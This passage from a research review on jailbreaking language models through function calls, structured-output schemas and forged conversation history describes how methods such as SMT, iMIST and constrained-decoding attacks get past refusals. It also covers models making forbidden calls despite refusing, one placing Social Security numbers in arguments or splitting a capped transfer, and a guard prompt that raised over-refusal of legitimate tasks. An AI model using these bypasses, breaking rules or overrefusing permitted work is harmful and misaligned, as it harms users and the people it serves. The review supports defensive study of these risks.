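Wu and colleagues discuss several defences. Providers could stop customers from forcing calls, but developers would then find it harder to make sure that a function runs when it should. Providers could give models as much safety training on function calls as on chat, which would cost money and might reduce accuracy. They could also filter arguments, though an attacker might evade the filter by encoding the text in a form that the model can still interpret.

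The fourth defence, and the only one they tested, is a short note that tells the model to check whether the function is safe and to put an apology in the argument if it isn't. Without the note, the attack succeeded on 86% to 100% of requests, depending on the model. With the note at the end of the function description, the attack succeeded on 10% of requests for the GPT-4 preview and on none for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The note worked just as well at the end of the user's message for three of the models, but the attack still succeeded on GPT-4o half the time.

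These results undercut the claim that a forced call makes refusal impossible. The models refused in the text of the argument, even though the calls were still forced and the parameter was still required. Apparently they only needed some indication that this was acceptable. At least for this attack, the weakness looks more like a gap in training than a limit of the interface.

The note would be difficult to use as a practical defence because the attacker writes both the function description and the user's message, so the provider would have to insert the note after receiving them. Wu and colleagues also tested it against only one fixed attack, and an attacker who knew about the note could try to write a schema that counters it.

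The best position for a warning may also depend on the attack. Pelrine's team had GPT-4 summarise a document containing a command to transfer money, and it called the transfer function. A warning in the assistant's instructions prevented this, but one in the function description did not. They concluded that GPT-4 gave the instructions more authority. Wu and colleagues didn't test warnings in the assistant's instructions, so the two findings are compatible, but they don't support a general rule that function descriptions are the best place for warnings.

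### Schemas that dictate the answer

A forced call makes the model write an argument. Some APIs also let the customer control which words the answer can contain. Developers use this feature, called structured output, to make sure a program can read the result. For example, a field might accept only "positive", "negative" or "neutral".

The usual method is constrained decoding. Before each step, the software works out the set A of tokens that the schema allows next. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

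P′(x) = P(x) / Σₐ P(a) for x in A, where the sum runs over all tokens a in A, and P′(x) = 0 otherwise.

If A contains only one token, that token's new probability is 1, even if the model originally gave it a very low probability. An attacker can therefore force an agreeable opening with a schema that permits nothing else, without the long search and access to the model's weights that GCG needs.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built two jailbreaks on this idea in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*. In the simpler one, the schema has a field with a single permitted value, which the model must copy into its answer. The value contains the harmful question and the start of an answer, which the model then continues in an unrestricted field. The user's message can be innocent, but the harmful text is in the schema, so a filter that checks schemas can catch it. The second attack evades such a filter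 by splitting the request between the message and a schema full of harmless-looking words. The model puts the request together only when it follows both.

On five sets of harmful requests, the second attack succeeded 94.3% to 99.5% of the time against several leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It still succeeded 75.8% of the time against a guard that examined the message and schema together. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues sent 520 AdvBench requests to GPT-4o as plain messages and got harmful answers to six, or about 1%. But a plain request is a much lower bar than a good chat jailbreak, and this comparison doesn't separate the effect of structured output from the effect of the disguise.

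They argue that safety training alone can't stop these attacks because the constraint acts outside the model. This is true of the forced part of the answer, but the harmful details come afterwards, in the part the model writes freely, where it could still refuse. The attacks' high success rates suggest that current models seldom do.

A schema can also help an attacker without containing anything suspicious. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) considers an attacker who asks for malware and supplies an ordinary Python grammar, so that the model can only answer in code and can't refuse in normal prose. The model could still refuse by writing a program that prints an apology, much as it could put a refusal in a function's argument, but it would have to find that option itself. According to the paper, customers can supply grammars to OpenAI for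 models including GPT-5 and to Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, and popular software for running models locally also supports them.

Many APIs offer structured output and function calling as separate features, but providers also use constrained decoding to make function arguments match their schemas. An attacker who can write a strict schema may therefore be able to dictate part of an argument in the same way.

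### Collecting an answer from many calls

A harmful answer can also be spread over several function-call arguments, as in iMIST, an attack that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models through Iterative Tool-Disguised Attacks via Reinforcement Learning*. They describe their work as the first to use function calling to jailbreak safety-trained models, but Wu and colleagues did so in 2024.

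iMIST divides a harmful request into parts and rewrites each as a task for someone with a respectable job. It then offers the target a set of invented functions. Each time the target calls one, the attacking program replies that the call succeeded, so the target carries on to the next. No function does anything. The program simply collects the arguments and turns them into an ordinary text answer.

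If that answer is too vague, a small neural network chooses whether to start again, go back a step, ask for more detail, add parameters to a function or replace the whole set of functions. The network learns during the attack from a reward that depends mainly on how harmful a judge rates the result.

Wang and colleagues tested three open models. They report scores from 0 to 1 rather than an attack success rate, and the scores give less credit to answers that comply but are useless. On DeepSeek-V3, with 50 harmful questions, iMIST scored 0.56 according to a judge called JADES, and the best of nine chat attacks scored 0.41. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B refused all 50 questions when asked directly and 32% of them under iMIST, which scored 0.41 against 0.22 for the best chat attack.

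JADES also guides iMIST, so the attack may learn to score well with JADES in particular. Under a second judge, StrongREJECT, iMIST's lead was much smaller on DeepSeek-V3 (0.60 against 0.57) but still substantial on GPT-OSS-120B (0.38 against 0.24). Wang and colleagues didn't test the same rewriting and learning in plain conversation, so iMIST's advantage could come from those parts and not from the function calls.

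They also ran two filters on the exchanges that the model hadn't refused. Llama Guard flagged 18% of iMIST's exchanges as unsafe, compared with 41% for plain harmful requests and 100% for two of the chat attacks. This adds to the 2024 Gemini finding, because it suggests that a filter that does read function calls may still fail to recognise what they contain. However, an attack doesn't need the function format to evade a filter. The other filter, ShieldLM, flagged 15% of iMIST's exchanges but only 7% of those from TAP, which writes its attacks in ordinary prose.

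### Forging the history of a conversation

In chat, an attacker who meets a refusal has to argue against it or start a new conversation. An attacker using the API can delete the refusal, because their own program stores the conversation and sends it back with each request. The ordinary process does not guarantee that this record is accurate.

*Beyond the Prompt* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this in an attack called Simulated Moderation Traces (SMT). The attacker presents the request as a test of a content filter, which needs examples of both acceptable and unacceptable text. One function supposedly produces the examples and another supposedly checks them, but neither exists outside its schema. The first function's description contains the harmful subject, and the attacker wants the argument that holds the unacceptable example.

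If the model refuses, SMT replaces the refusal in the record with a forged call, then adds a forged error message saying that the example failed the check. In the next request, the model appears to have already accepted the task and to have a technical fault to correct. SMT does the same if the model cooperates but writes something too mild. Crescendo, the chat attack that escalates gradually, depends on the model's real earlier answers, whereas SMT can forge earlier answers.

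Liu and colleagues limit SMT to three conversations of up to three turns each, for a maximum of nine queries. They tested six commercial models from five companies on two sets of harmful requests, SafeBench-Tiny with 50 and JailbreakBench with 100. The average attack success rate was 99.67% on the first set and 98.33% on the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most resistant, but SMT still succeeded on 98% and 91% of requests, respectively. Most attacks needed only one or two queries.

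SMT works only for customers with direct API access, and Liu and colleagues excluded services that fix their schemas on the server. They also measured only harmful text, and no function carried out a harmful action.

### A chat attack with a better average

Liu and colleagues ran eight other attacks on the same models, and their results complicate the idea that models are easier to jailbreak through function calls. Wu and colleagues' attack had lost much of its effectiveness on some models. It reached only 26% and 5% on the two sets with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though it still reached 90% and 98% with GPT-4o. It averaged 72.3% and 73.7% across all six models.

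A chat attack called CC-BOS did better without using functions, averaging 94.0% and 85.5%. It phrases harmful requests in Classical Chinese and uses a search algorithm to improve the wording. Its success may be another case of mismatched generalisation, like the Base64 attacks.

Much of the difference comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, where CC-BOS succeeded on 78% of JailbreakBench requests and Wu and colleagues' function-call attack succeeded on 5%. Over the other five models the two attacks were about equal, at 87.0% for CC-BOS and 87.4% for the function-call attack. On GPT-5.4 the function-call attack succeeded more often, at 59% compared with 36% for CC-BOS.

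The attacks also had very different budgets, because Liu and colleagues kept each one's default settings.

| Attack | Most queries allowed | Average queries used | ASR, language model as judge | ASR, HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-BOS (chat) | 55 | 8.3 and 13.4 | 94.0% and 85.5% | 59.3% and 44.2% |
| Wu and colleagues (function call) | 5 | 2.5 and 2.4 | 72.3% and 73.7% | 74.7% and 70.8% |
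| SMT (function calls) | 9 | 1.5 and 1.4 | 99.7% and 98.3% | 99.7% and 98.3% |

Each cell with two figures gives SafeBench-Tiny first and JailbreakBench second. CC-BOS had eleven times as many attempts as Wu and colleagues' attack. That may not matter much to a patient attacker, but a provider could notice dozens of similar requests from one account. Liu and colleagues also compared the attacks with equal budgets of one to nine queries, but only on GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. SMT was the strongest with three or more queries. On GPT-5.4, another attack that needs only one query did better than SMT at some of the smallest budgets.

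More tries also give a judge more chances to make a mistake, because an attack stops as soon as the judge accepts an answer. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent. An attack that never produces anything harmful would appear to succeed on 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% of requests with five tries, and on 1 − 0.95⁵⁵ ≈ 94% with 55. Real mistakes aren't independent, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still favour attacks that allow more tries.

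The choice of judge reverses the order of the first two attacks in the table. The main judge was GPT-5.4-Nano, a small language model that scored answers from 0 to 100 in steps of 20 and counted 60 as a success. The second judge was a classifier from HarmBench, a standard test of jailbreaks. On the classifier, CC-BOS did much worse than Wu and colleagues' attack. Liu and colleagues attribute this result to the classifier's poor understanding of Classical Chinese.

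They are probably right, at least for Claude. Three members of their team read the Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers on SafeBench-Tiny without knowing which attack had produced them. They counted 89% of the CC-BOS attacks as successful, close to the language model's 90% and far from the classifier's 54%. But CC-BOS answers averaged only about 61, barely above the threshold, while SMT's averaged 74 and 77 on the two sets. A stricter definition of success would therefore lower CC-BOS's success rate more than SMT's.

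Wu and colleagues used a GPT-4 preview to judge whether each attack had worked, but that model was also one of the six targets, so in that test it graded its own answers.

### The same attack with and without functions

Comparing an attack in Classical Chinese with one about a novel can show which attack is better, but not whether functions make jailbreaking easier, because almost everything else differs too. Liu and colleagues ran a much better test by removing the functions from SMT and keeping its story, examples and forged errors in an ordinary conversation. They also tested both versions without the forged history, so that every attempt started afresh.

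| ASR on SafeBench-Tiny | Functions and forged history | Functions only | Chat and forged history | Chat only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 88% | 94% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 82% | 76% | 34% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 98% | 100% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 50% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 96% | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 99.7% | 92.0% | 70.0% | 42.0% |

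Functions raise the average from 42% to 92% without the forged history, and from 70% to 99.7% with it. This is the strongest evidence so far that the same idea can work better through function calls than through chat, although it comes from one attack and 50 requests.

The averages hide large differences between models. DeepSeek V4 Flash is almost equally vulnerable through chat and through function calls. On GPT-4o and Qwen3-Max, a forged history in chat works nearly as well as the full attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt in chat but complied with 88% of requests when the same attack used functions. Its safety training seems very effective against this story in conversation but seems to carry over poorly to function arguments.

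SMT apparently doesn't force the model to call a function, since Liu and colleagues describe what happens when the model refuses to. When Wu and colleagues made their call optional, GPT-4o almost never produced harmful content, which suggested that forcing the call was the main problem. But SMT got GPT-4o to produce it on 88% of requests, even without a forged history. Perhaps forcing the call mattered so much in the earlier experiment because the story about a novel wasn't very convincing, and a more plausible task can persuade the model to make the call by itself.

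Liu and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why schemas might have this effect. In Qwen3.5-9B, an open model whose formatting is public, they found that the software puts function schemas in the system part of the context, next to the rules that the model should treat as most important. The model may therefore treat a customer's text in a schema as authoritative. Commercial models may arrange their context differently, and this explanation doesn't account for why DeepSeek V4 Flash is just as vulnerable in chat.

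### A guard that reads the whole record

Ordinary defences had little effect on SMT, the function attack, but a much larger effect on CC-BOS, the chat attack. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Liu and colleagues limited the length of answers, made the model's choice of words less random, reminded it to check for harm and used a second model to screen each request. Together, these four defences reduced SMT's success rate from 98% to 78% and CC-BOS's from 90% to 44%.

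FCGuard, a defence for function calling, is an instruction in the system prompt to look for harmful intent in the whole record, including schemas, arguments, function results and earlier turns. It also warns about common disguises, such as a claim that the request is a security test.

| ASR on SafeBench-Tiny | Wu and colleagues' attack, without and with FCGuard | SMT, without and with FCGuard |
|---|---|---|
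| GPT-4o | 90% → 80% | 100% → 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 88% → 84% | 100% → 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% → 4% | 100% → 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% → 44% | 100% → 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% → 0% | 98% → 0% |

FCGuard stopped both attacks completely on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it was nearly useless against SMT on GPT-4o, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Because the guard is only an instruction, it depends on the target model's own ability to recognize an attack. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 evidently had that ability, but without the instruction SMT succeeded against them every time or almost every time. Liu and colleagues call FCGuard a prototype and leave open how well it would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

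The guard also made models refuse legitimate tasks more often. On 176 harmless tasks that look sensitive, GPT-5.4's refusal rate rose from 10.2% to 22.7%, and GPT-4o's rose from zero to 7.4%. On 258 simple and plainly innocent function calls, GPT-5.4's refusal rate rose from zero to 5.4%.

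## Does a model that refuses in words also refuse to act?

In the attacks on function arguments, the functions did nothing, and the attacker wanted only the text the model generated. But a call to a real function can itself cause harm, such as by opening a patient's record or moving money, and a refusal in the accompanying answer doesn't undo it.

In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues built AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks with functions for carrying them out, and found models surprisingly willing to do them. The same year, Kumar and colleagues gave a GPT-4o agent control of a web browser and had people rewrite the harmful requests. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that the agent pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours, although it refused the same requests in chat. Rewriting a request can by itself be a jailbreak, so the browser may explain only part of that result.

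AgentHarm recorded both refusals and completed harm, but not how often they occurred together. If a model refuses in half of its runs and does harm in half, these could be the same runs or entirely different ones.

### Refusing and calling in the same run

Cartagena and Teixeira designed the GAP benchmark to count the overlap. They set up assistants for work in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, human resources, law and computer infrastructure, and gave each one four or five mock functions. A user then tries to get restricted data, sometimes by asking directly and sometimes by claiming authority or inventing an emergency. For each run x, let F(x) be the set of forbidden calls that the model attempts:

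GAP(x) = 1 if the final answer refuses and contains no protected data, and F(x) ≠ ∅; otherwise GAP(x) = 0.

Fixed code decides whether a call is forbidden, so no language model has to judge it. Cartagena and Teixeira ran six models with three system prompts. One was neutral, one told the model to check that each call was authorised, and one encouraged it to call functions freely. They collected 17,420 usable runs. The table covers the 13,533 that involved restricted data, and the rest were legitimate requests.

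| Model | Forbidden call, neutral prompt | Forbidden call, safety prompt | Forbidden call, encouraging prompt | GAP, neutral | GAP, safety | GAP, encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% | 21% | 7% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% | 8% | 6% | 9% |
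| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% | 7% | 4% | 8% |

Even with the safety prompt, models refused in words but still made a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the runs with that prompt. Roughly 35% of all runs with the prompt contained a forbidden call, so most forbidden calls came without a refusal. A model that never refuses would have a GAP rate of zero, however many forbidden calls it made.

A more informative measure is the share of refusals in which the model had also made a forbidden call. With the encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and had made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%), compared with 7% for Claude. With the safety prompt, the share ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek.

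Claude's good results come largely from making fewer calls. With the neutral prompt, it called no function in 74% of runs. Of the runs in which it did call one, 76% included a forbidden call, not far below the 85% to 89% for the other models. DeepSeek's odd improvement with the encouraging prompt similarly came from making fewer calls of every kind.

The benchmark checks for a refusal in the model's final answer, after all the calls have finished. A model could therefore look up data, identify it as restricted only after retrieving it, and decline to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that this is an unlikely explanation for the 76% of the 219 cases with only one forbidden call. But this behaviour would produce exactly that pattern, one lookup followed by a refusal. The lookup is still a violation, though less serious than sending the data to someone.

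In some runs, GPT-5.2 blanked out personal details in its answer but wrote the real values, such as Social Security numbers, into a function's arguments.

### Rules that the model can't see

Cartagena and Teixeira also compared runs with and without runtime rules, which block a forbidden call before it executes. The rules did not detectably change how often models attempted forbidden calls. The largest change for any model was 4.5 percentage points, but the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 10 to 13 points, so the rules may have had a small effect.

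This result follows almost directly from the design. The model gets no information about a rule until the program blocks a call, and by then the run already counts as unsafe, so the rule can hardly deter that call. Announcing the rules in the system prompt would have tested deterrence better.

With the neutral prompt, the rules reduced the share of runs in which protected details reached the user. The reduction was 6 percentage points for Claude, 31 for GLM, and in between for the other models. This is the usual purpose of enforcement outside the model, which works without changing the actions the model attempts.

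### A refusal beside the call

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) avoid the problem of late refusals by looking at text the model writes in the same turn as the call, before it sees any result. They gave seven open models a single function, which fetches a web page, and asked them to use a particular page for each of 296 harmful purposes.

The models made 1,274 calls in response to these requests. For about 428 of them (33.6%), the same turn also contained a refusal on safety grounds. The rate was 47% for Mistral-Nemo-12B, 44% for Hermes-3 and zero for Mistral-7B, which made only 23 calls. These models can evidently write a refusal and a call in the same turn, without any surprising data to explain the inconsistency.

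A model can also do the opposite and give a harmful answer in words without calling the function. Mistral-7B didn't call the function in 273 cases, but in 64.5% of those it gave a harmful answer using knowledge from its training. Counting only function calls would make it look like the safest of the seven models.

Fetching a public page does little damage on its own, so this experiment provides less evidence about dangerous actions than the term "harmful call" suggests. It measures harm mainly by the answer the model gives after the call. On average across the models, 74.5% of these answers were harmful.

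### The same request with and without functions

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) test whether a model that refuses a request in chat also avoids an unsafe call when it has functions available. They wrote 2,304 prompts in groups of three. Each group presents the same request as plain chat, to an assistant with functions, and to an assistant with functions under added pressure, such as a claim of special authority. Half of the requests are harmful, so each model is tested on 384 harmful groups.

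Twenty fixed checks look for forbidden actions in finance, healthcare, education and law. One check fires if the model sets an argument that asks for protected health information, for example. The main measure, conditioned divergence, leaves out requests that the model was willing to answer in chat:

D = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with functions) / (requests refused in chat)

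Qwen3-14B refused 75.3% of the 384 harmful requests in chat, or about 289. When given functions and no added pressure, it made unsafe calls on 51.9% of those 289, or about 150. It made about 209 unsafe calls across all 384 requests, so about 59 came from the 95 requests it hadn't refused in chat, a rate of 62%. The rate of unsafe calls was therefore only about 10 percentage points lower for requests Qwen had refused in chat.

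The last column below repeats this calculation for the other models.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that refusals in chat don't predict safe calls. This is fair when comparing models, since Qwen and Llama refuse equally often in chat but differ greatly in how safe their calls are. Within each model, though, requests refused in chat led to unsafe calls less often than other requests. The rate roughly halves for Llama, while the difference for Command-R is small enough to be chance. A refusal in chat is therefore weak evidence that the model will also avoid the unsafe call.

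Command-R's low rate has the same weakness as Claude's in the GAP benchmark. Command-R called a function on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

The added pressure had less effect than the functions. The pressure raised the rate on refused requests from 52% to 66% for Qwen and from 29% to 35% for Mistral, but not for the other three models. A system prompt with safety reminders reduced the rate for every model, from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

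### Could the wording explain the difference?

The chat and function prompts in Gupta's experiment have the same intent but are not worded identically. The function prompts name the functions and tell the model to use them, which could itself encourage a call. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this wording from the effect of function calling itself.

It is also unclear whether every chat refusal shows that the model was unwilling, rather than unable, to help. One prompt asks for a student's full academic history by email. Llama's entire answer, "I can't fulfill that request," counts as a refusal, but it would also be true of a model with no access to student records.

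Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) provide the best check on both points in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They gave eight open models AgentHarm's requests word for word and changed only the system prompt, the available functions and a short instruction about how to respond. They worded each instruction three ways and averaged the results.

All eight models refused less often when instructed to act than in plain chat. The drop ranged from 15.5 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Refusals also fell in every model, by 8.5 to 54.5 points, when the models could see the functions but were told to answer in ordinary prose. A system prompt that described the model as an autonomous assistant, without any functions, had little consistent effect.

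The wording of the user's request therefore can't explain the whole difference. Confusion between "cannot" and "will not" can't explain it either, at least for most of the models, because in plain chat about 5% of responses or fewer cited only a lack of access. The evidence is less clear for the two Llama models, which refused without giving a reason in about 65% and 71% of responses. The scoring also differs slightly between conditions, since a language model judged the chat answers while a program checked the calls for the relevant function.

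Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested the same prompts with and without functions in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. In one example, the model declined to move $2,000 when it had no functions, but with functions it sent $1,000 twice, although the rules prohibited splitting a transfer. In chat, Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules, but with functions it broke them or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. The users weren't asking for anything malicious, so the experiment tests obedience to a company's policy more than safety training.

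All of these experiments used simulated functions. The GAP functions return data to anyone who calls them, and Gupta and colleagues recorded the calls without running them. Real systems have logins and permission checks, which might change the model's behaviour as well as the outcome. The measured rates are therefore better evidence of what models propose than of how much damage the models would do.

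### A signal for refusal

Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that one direction in the space of these vectors strongly influences refusals in chat. According to *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), Arditi and colleagues showed that removing this direction suppresses refusals and adding it can make a model refuse harmless requests.

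Researchers find the direction by subtracting averages. Let μ₁ be the average vector for harmful prompts and μ₀ the average for harmless ones, both at the last token before the model starts its answer. The refusal direction r is the difference scaled to length 1, and the refusal activation a measures how far a particular prompt's vector x extends along it:

r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖, a = x · r

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If the harmful average is (4, 3) and the harmless one is (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a harmful request has the vector (3, 4) in chat and (2, 1) when functions are available. Its refusal activation is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 in chat but only 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 with functions.

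Gupta and colleagues tested whether this drop causes unsafe calls by restoring the refusal activation to its chat value, a technique called activation patching. In the example, this means adding 3r to the function vector, which gives (3.8, 3.4). The refusal activation is 5 again, but the vector still differs from the chat vector, (3, 4), because patching removes only the difference in refusal activation.

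| Model | Activation falls with functions? | How well low activation predicts unsafe calls (AUC) | Unsafe calls removed by patching | Removed because the model made a safe call instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 0.81 | 24% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 0.76 | 20% | 6% |
| Command-R-7B | Yes | 0.77 | 34% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | 0.79 | 90% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No clear change | 0.86 | 13% | 3% |

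The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt with an unsafe call has a lower refusal activation than a randomly chosen prompt without one. Guessing would give 0.5, so refusal activation predicts unsafe calls better than chance in all five models.

The signal is much less useful for explaining why models are less safe when functions are available. Llama has the highest AUC, but its activation doesn't clearly fall when functions are available, so a fall can't be what makes it less safe. In four of the models, patching removed only a minority of unsafe calls. It removed 90% of Gemma's, but nearly all of that reduction came from Gemma making no call at all, and Gemma had few unsafe calls to begin with. Of the calls the patched models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. Restoring the signal seems to make models act less often without making them better at choosing what to do.

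Pushing the models further along the direction had a similar drawback. In Mistral and Llama, a push strong enough to stop nearly all unsafe calls also stopped 87% to 90% of calls on harmless requests.

The refusal direction may not control refusal in every model. When Gupta and colleagues removed it, refusals in chat fell in Command-R, Mistral and Llama, as expected, but rose from 78% to 94% in Qwen and from 66% to 100% in Gemma. Only Command-R's direction passed Arditi's test that removing it should barely affect answers to harmless prompts.

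Rodríguez and colleagues explain this somewhat differently. When functions were available, they could still tell harmful from harmless requests by reading the models' internal vectors, even with a direction calculated from chat alone. The vectors moved along this direction, but no more than along random ones, so some of the fall that Gupta's team measured may be a general effect of a different kind of prompt. The threshold for refusal changed more clearly. At an internal reading of harm that would lead a model to refuse in chat, it often made the function call, and it refused only when the reading was considerably higher.

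Refusals were also easier to break with functions than in chat. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model refused in both settings and ran GCG, which optimises adversarial suffixes, for up to 40 steps. On Llama-3.1-70B, it broke every refusal with functions and none in chat. On Qwen3-8B, it broke 92% with functions and 25% in chat. On the two Gemma-4 models, it broke only 20% and 25% with functions and none in chat.

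These internal measurements require a model's weights, so all of them come from open models, mostly with fewer than 35 billion parameters. The GAP results show a similar mismatch in larger commercial models, but they can't show whether it has the same internal cause.

### Narrow safety training, or pressure to finish the task?

Wei and colleagues attributed many jailbreaks to safety training that covers fewer kinds of text than a model's general training. Function calls seem to fit this account. The models understand the request and can fill in the arguments correctly, and Rodríguez and colleagues found that they still detect the harm, but the refusal does not carry over to the call. Wu and colleagues' chat control also suggested this, but they had forced the call, whereas the models in Nawal's and Gupta's experiments were free to answer in words.

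Safety training on text clearly has some effect on calls, contrary to a strict version of the account. Nawal and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as well as their open models. These three fetched the page for 21% to 44% of harmful requests, compared with 93% to 99% when they only had to summarise it.

Nawal and colleagues also trained their open models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless examples, none of which contained function calls. Afterwards, function calls on new harmful requests fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, while calls on harmless requests stayed at 95% or higher. The other four models lost some or all of their ability to use the function normally, so their results are hard to interpret. Each model was trained only once, so this is only pilot evidence, but it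 shows that training a model to refuse in text can also reduce its function calls on harmful requests.

Wei's other cause, competing objectives, probably contributes too. A prompt that includes functions gives the model both a task and a means of completing it. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* reports that such prompts create a strong default towards calling functions, which other internal features have to suppress. This would explain why just showing a model the functions reduces refusals, and why five of the six GAP models made more forbidden calls when the system prompt encouraged function use.

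If models lean towards acting, giving them an explicit way to decline should help. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes MOSAIC, which adds a separate safety check and makes refusal one of the actions a model can choose. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-5 went from refusing none of the harmful tasks to refusing over 90%. They had refused none partly because they had no refusal action, but GPT-4o's harm score also fell, from 0.31 to 0.07. Wu and colleagues saw something similar when a short note let models put an apology in a function argument.

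None of these experiments can show how much each cause contributes, because none of the researchers examined how the companies had trained the models. Nawal and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by training models on written refusals alone, on withheld calls alone, and on both, with the same training budget each time.

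## How does text in a function's result take over the next call?

In an injection through a function result, the user makes an ordinary request, unlike the harmful ones in the refusal experiments, and text from a third party changes what the model does in response.

Take the email assistant again. The user asks for a summary of today's mail, and one of today's messages comes from an attacker.

1. The model calls the reading function, and the attacker's message enters the context as part of the function result.
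2. The start of a summary is now one likely continuation. If part of the attacker's message reads like a request to forward the mail, a call to the sending function becomes a stronger candidate than it was before.
3. If the model writes that call, the program executes it and adds a confirmation to the context. The model can then write the summary as well, so the user still gets the expected answer.

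A model that ignored every instruction in a function result would be safe from this attack but much less useful. A user may want the assistant to do whatever Dana's latest email asks, or a coding assistant to follow the setup steps in a file. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, call these context-dependent tasks, because the right action depends on what the agent finds. They point out that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's request specifies completely. Such benchmarks can overrate a defence that ignores whatever the results suggest.

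The attacker's message can change the next call in three ways.

| Effect | What the user asked for | What the attacker's message does | The next call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong function | A summary of today's mail | Asks the assistant to forward the mail | Sends a message, which the user never requested |
| Wrong arguments | A summary, and a note to Dana about Thursday | Claims that Dana has a new address | Sends the note to the attacker |
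| Private data in an argument | A reply to the message | Asks for replies to include recent subject lines | Sends the reply to the right person with private details in the body |

One attack can combine these effects, and theft usually does. A program that checks only whether the function suits the request can catch the first effect but will miss the other two.

### Two benchmarks that count calls

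Greshake's team demonstrated this kind of attack in 2023 but did not measure how often it worked. Two benchmarks from 2024 measured success rates based on what the agent did rather than what it wrote to the user.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang et al., 2024) tests which function a model calls after it receives a result containing an attacker's instruction. The test starts after the model's first call, when the researchers give it that result. They wrote 17 user requests, each of which needs a function that retrieves text an outsider might have written, such as a product review or a shared note. They also wrote 62 attacker instructions. Thirty do direct harm, for example by transferring money or unlocking the front door. The other 32 steal data, which takes two calls, one to fetch the data and one to email it out. Combining every request with every instruction gives 1,054 cases.

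Each case was run twice, the second time with an added sentence telling the model to ignore all earlier instructions, similar to one Perez and Ribeiro used in 2022. The "prompted" agents in the table learned from a text prompt how to call functions, while OpenAI had trained the "fine-tuned" ones to do it.

| Agent | Attacker's instruction alone | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 23.6% | 47.0% |
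| GPT-4, fine-tuned | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 23.7% | 39.8% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 3.8% | 8.4% |
| Claude 2, prompted | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| Llama 2 70B, prompted | 86.9% | 88.2% |

These rates leave out responses that were too malformed to classify. The added sentence doubled the success rate on prompted GPT-4 but reduced it on Claude 2, perhaps because Claude 2 had learned to recognise that wording as an attack.

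In the data-stealing cases, prompted GPT-4 fetched the private data 32.7% of the time. Once it had done so, it sent the data to the attacker 97.7% of the time, so nearly all the attacks that failed did so at the first call.

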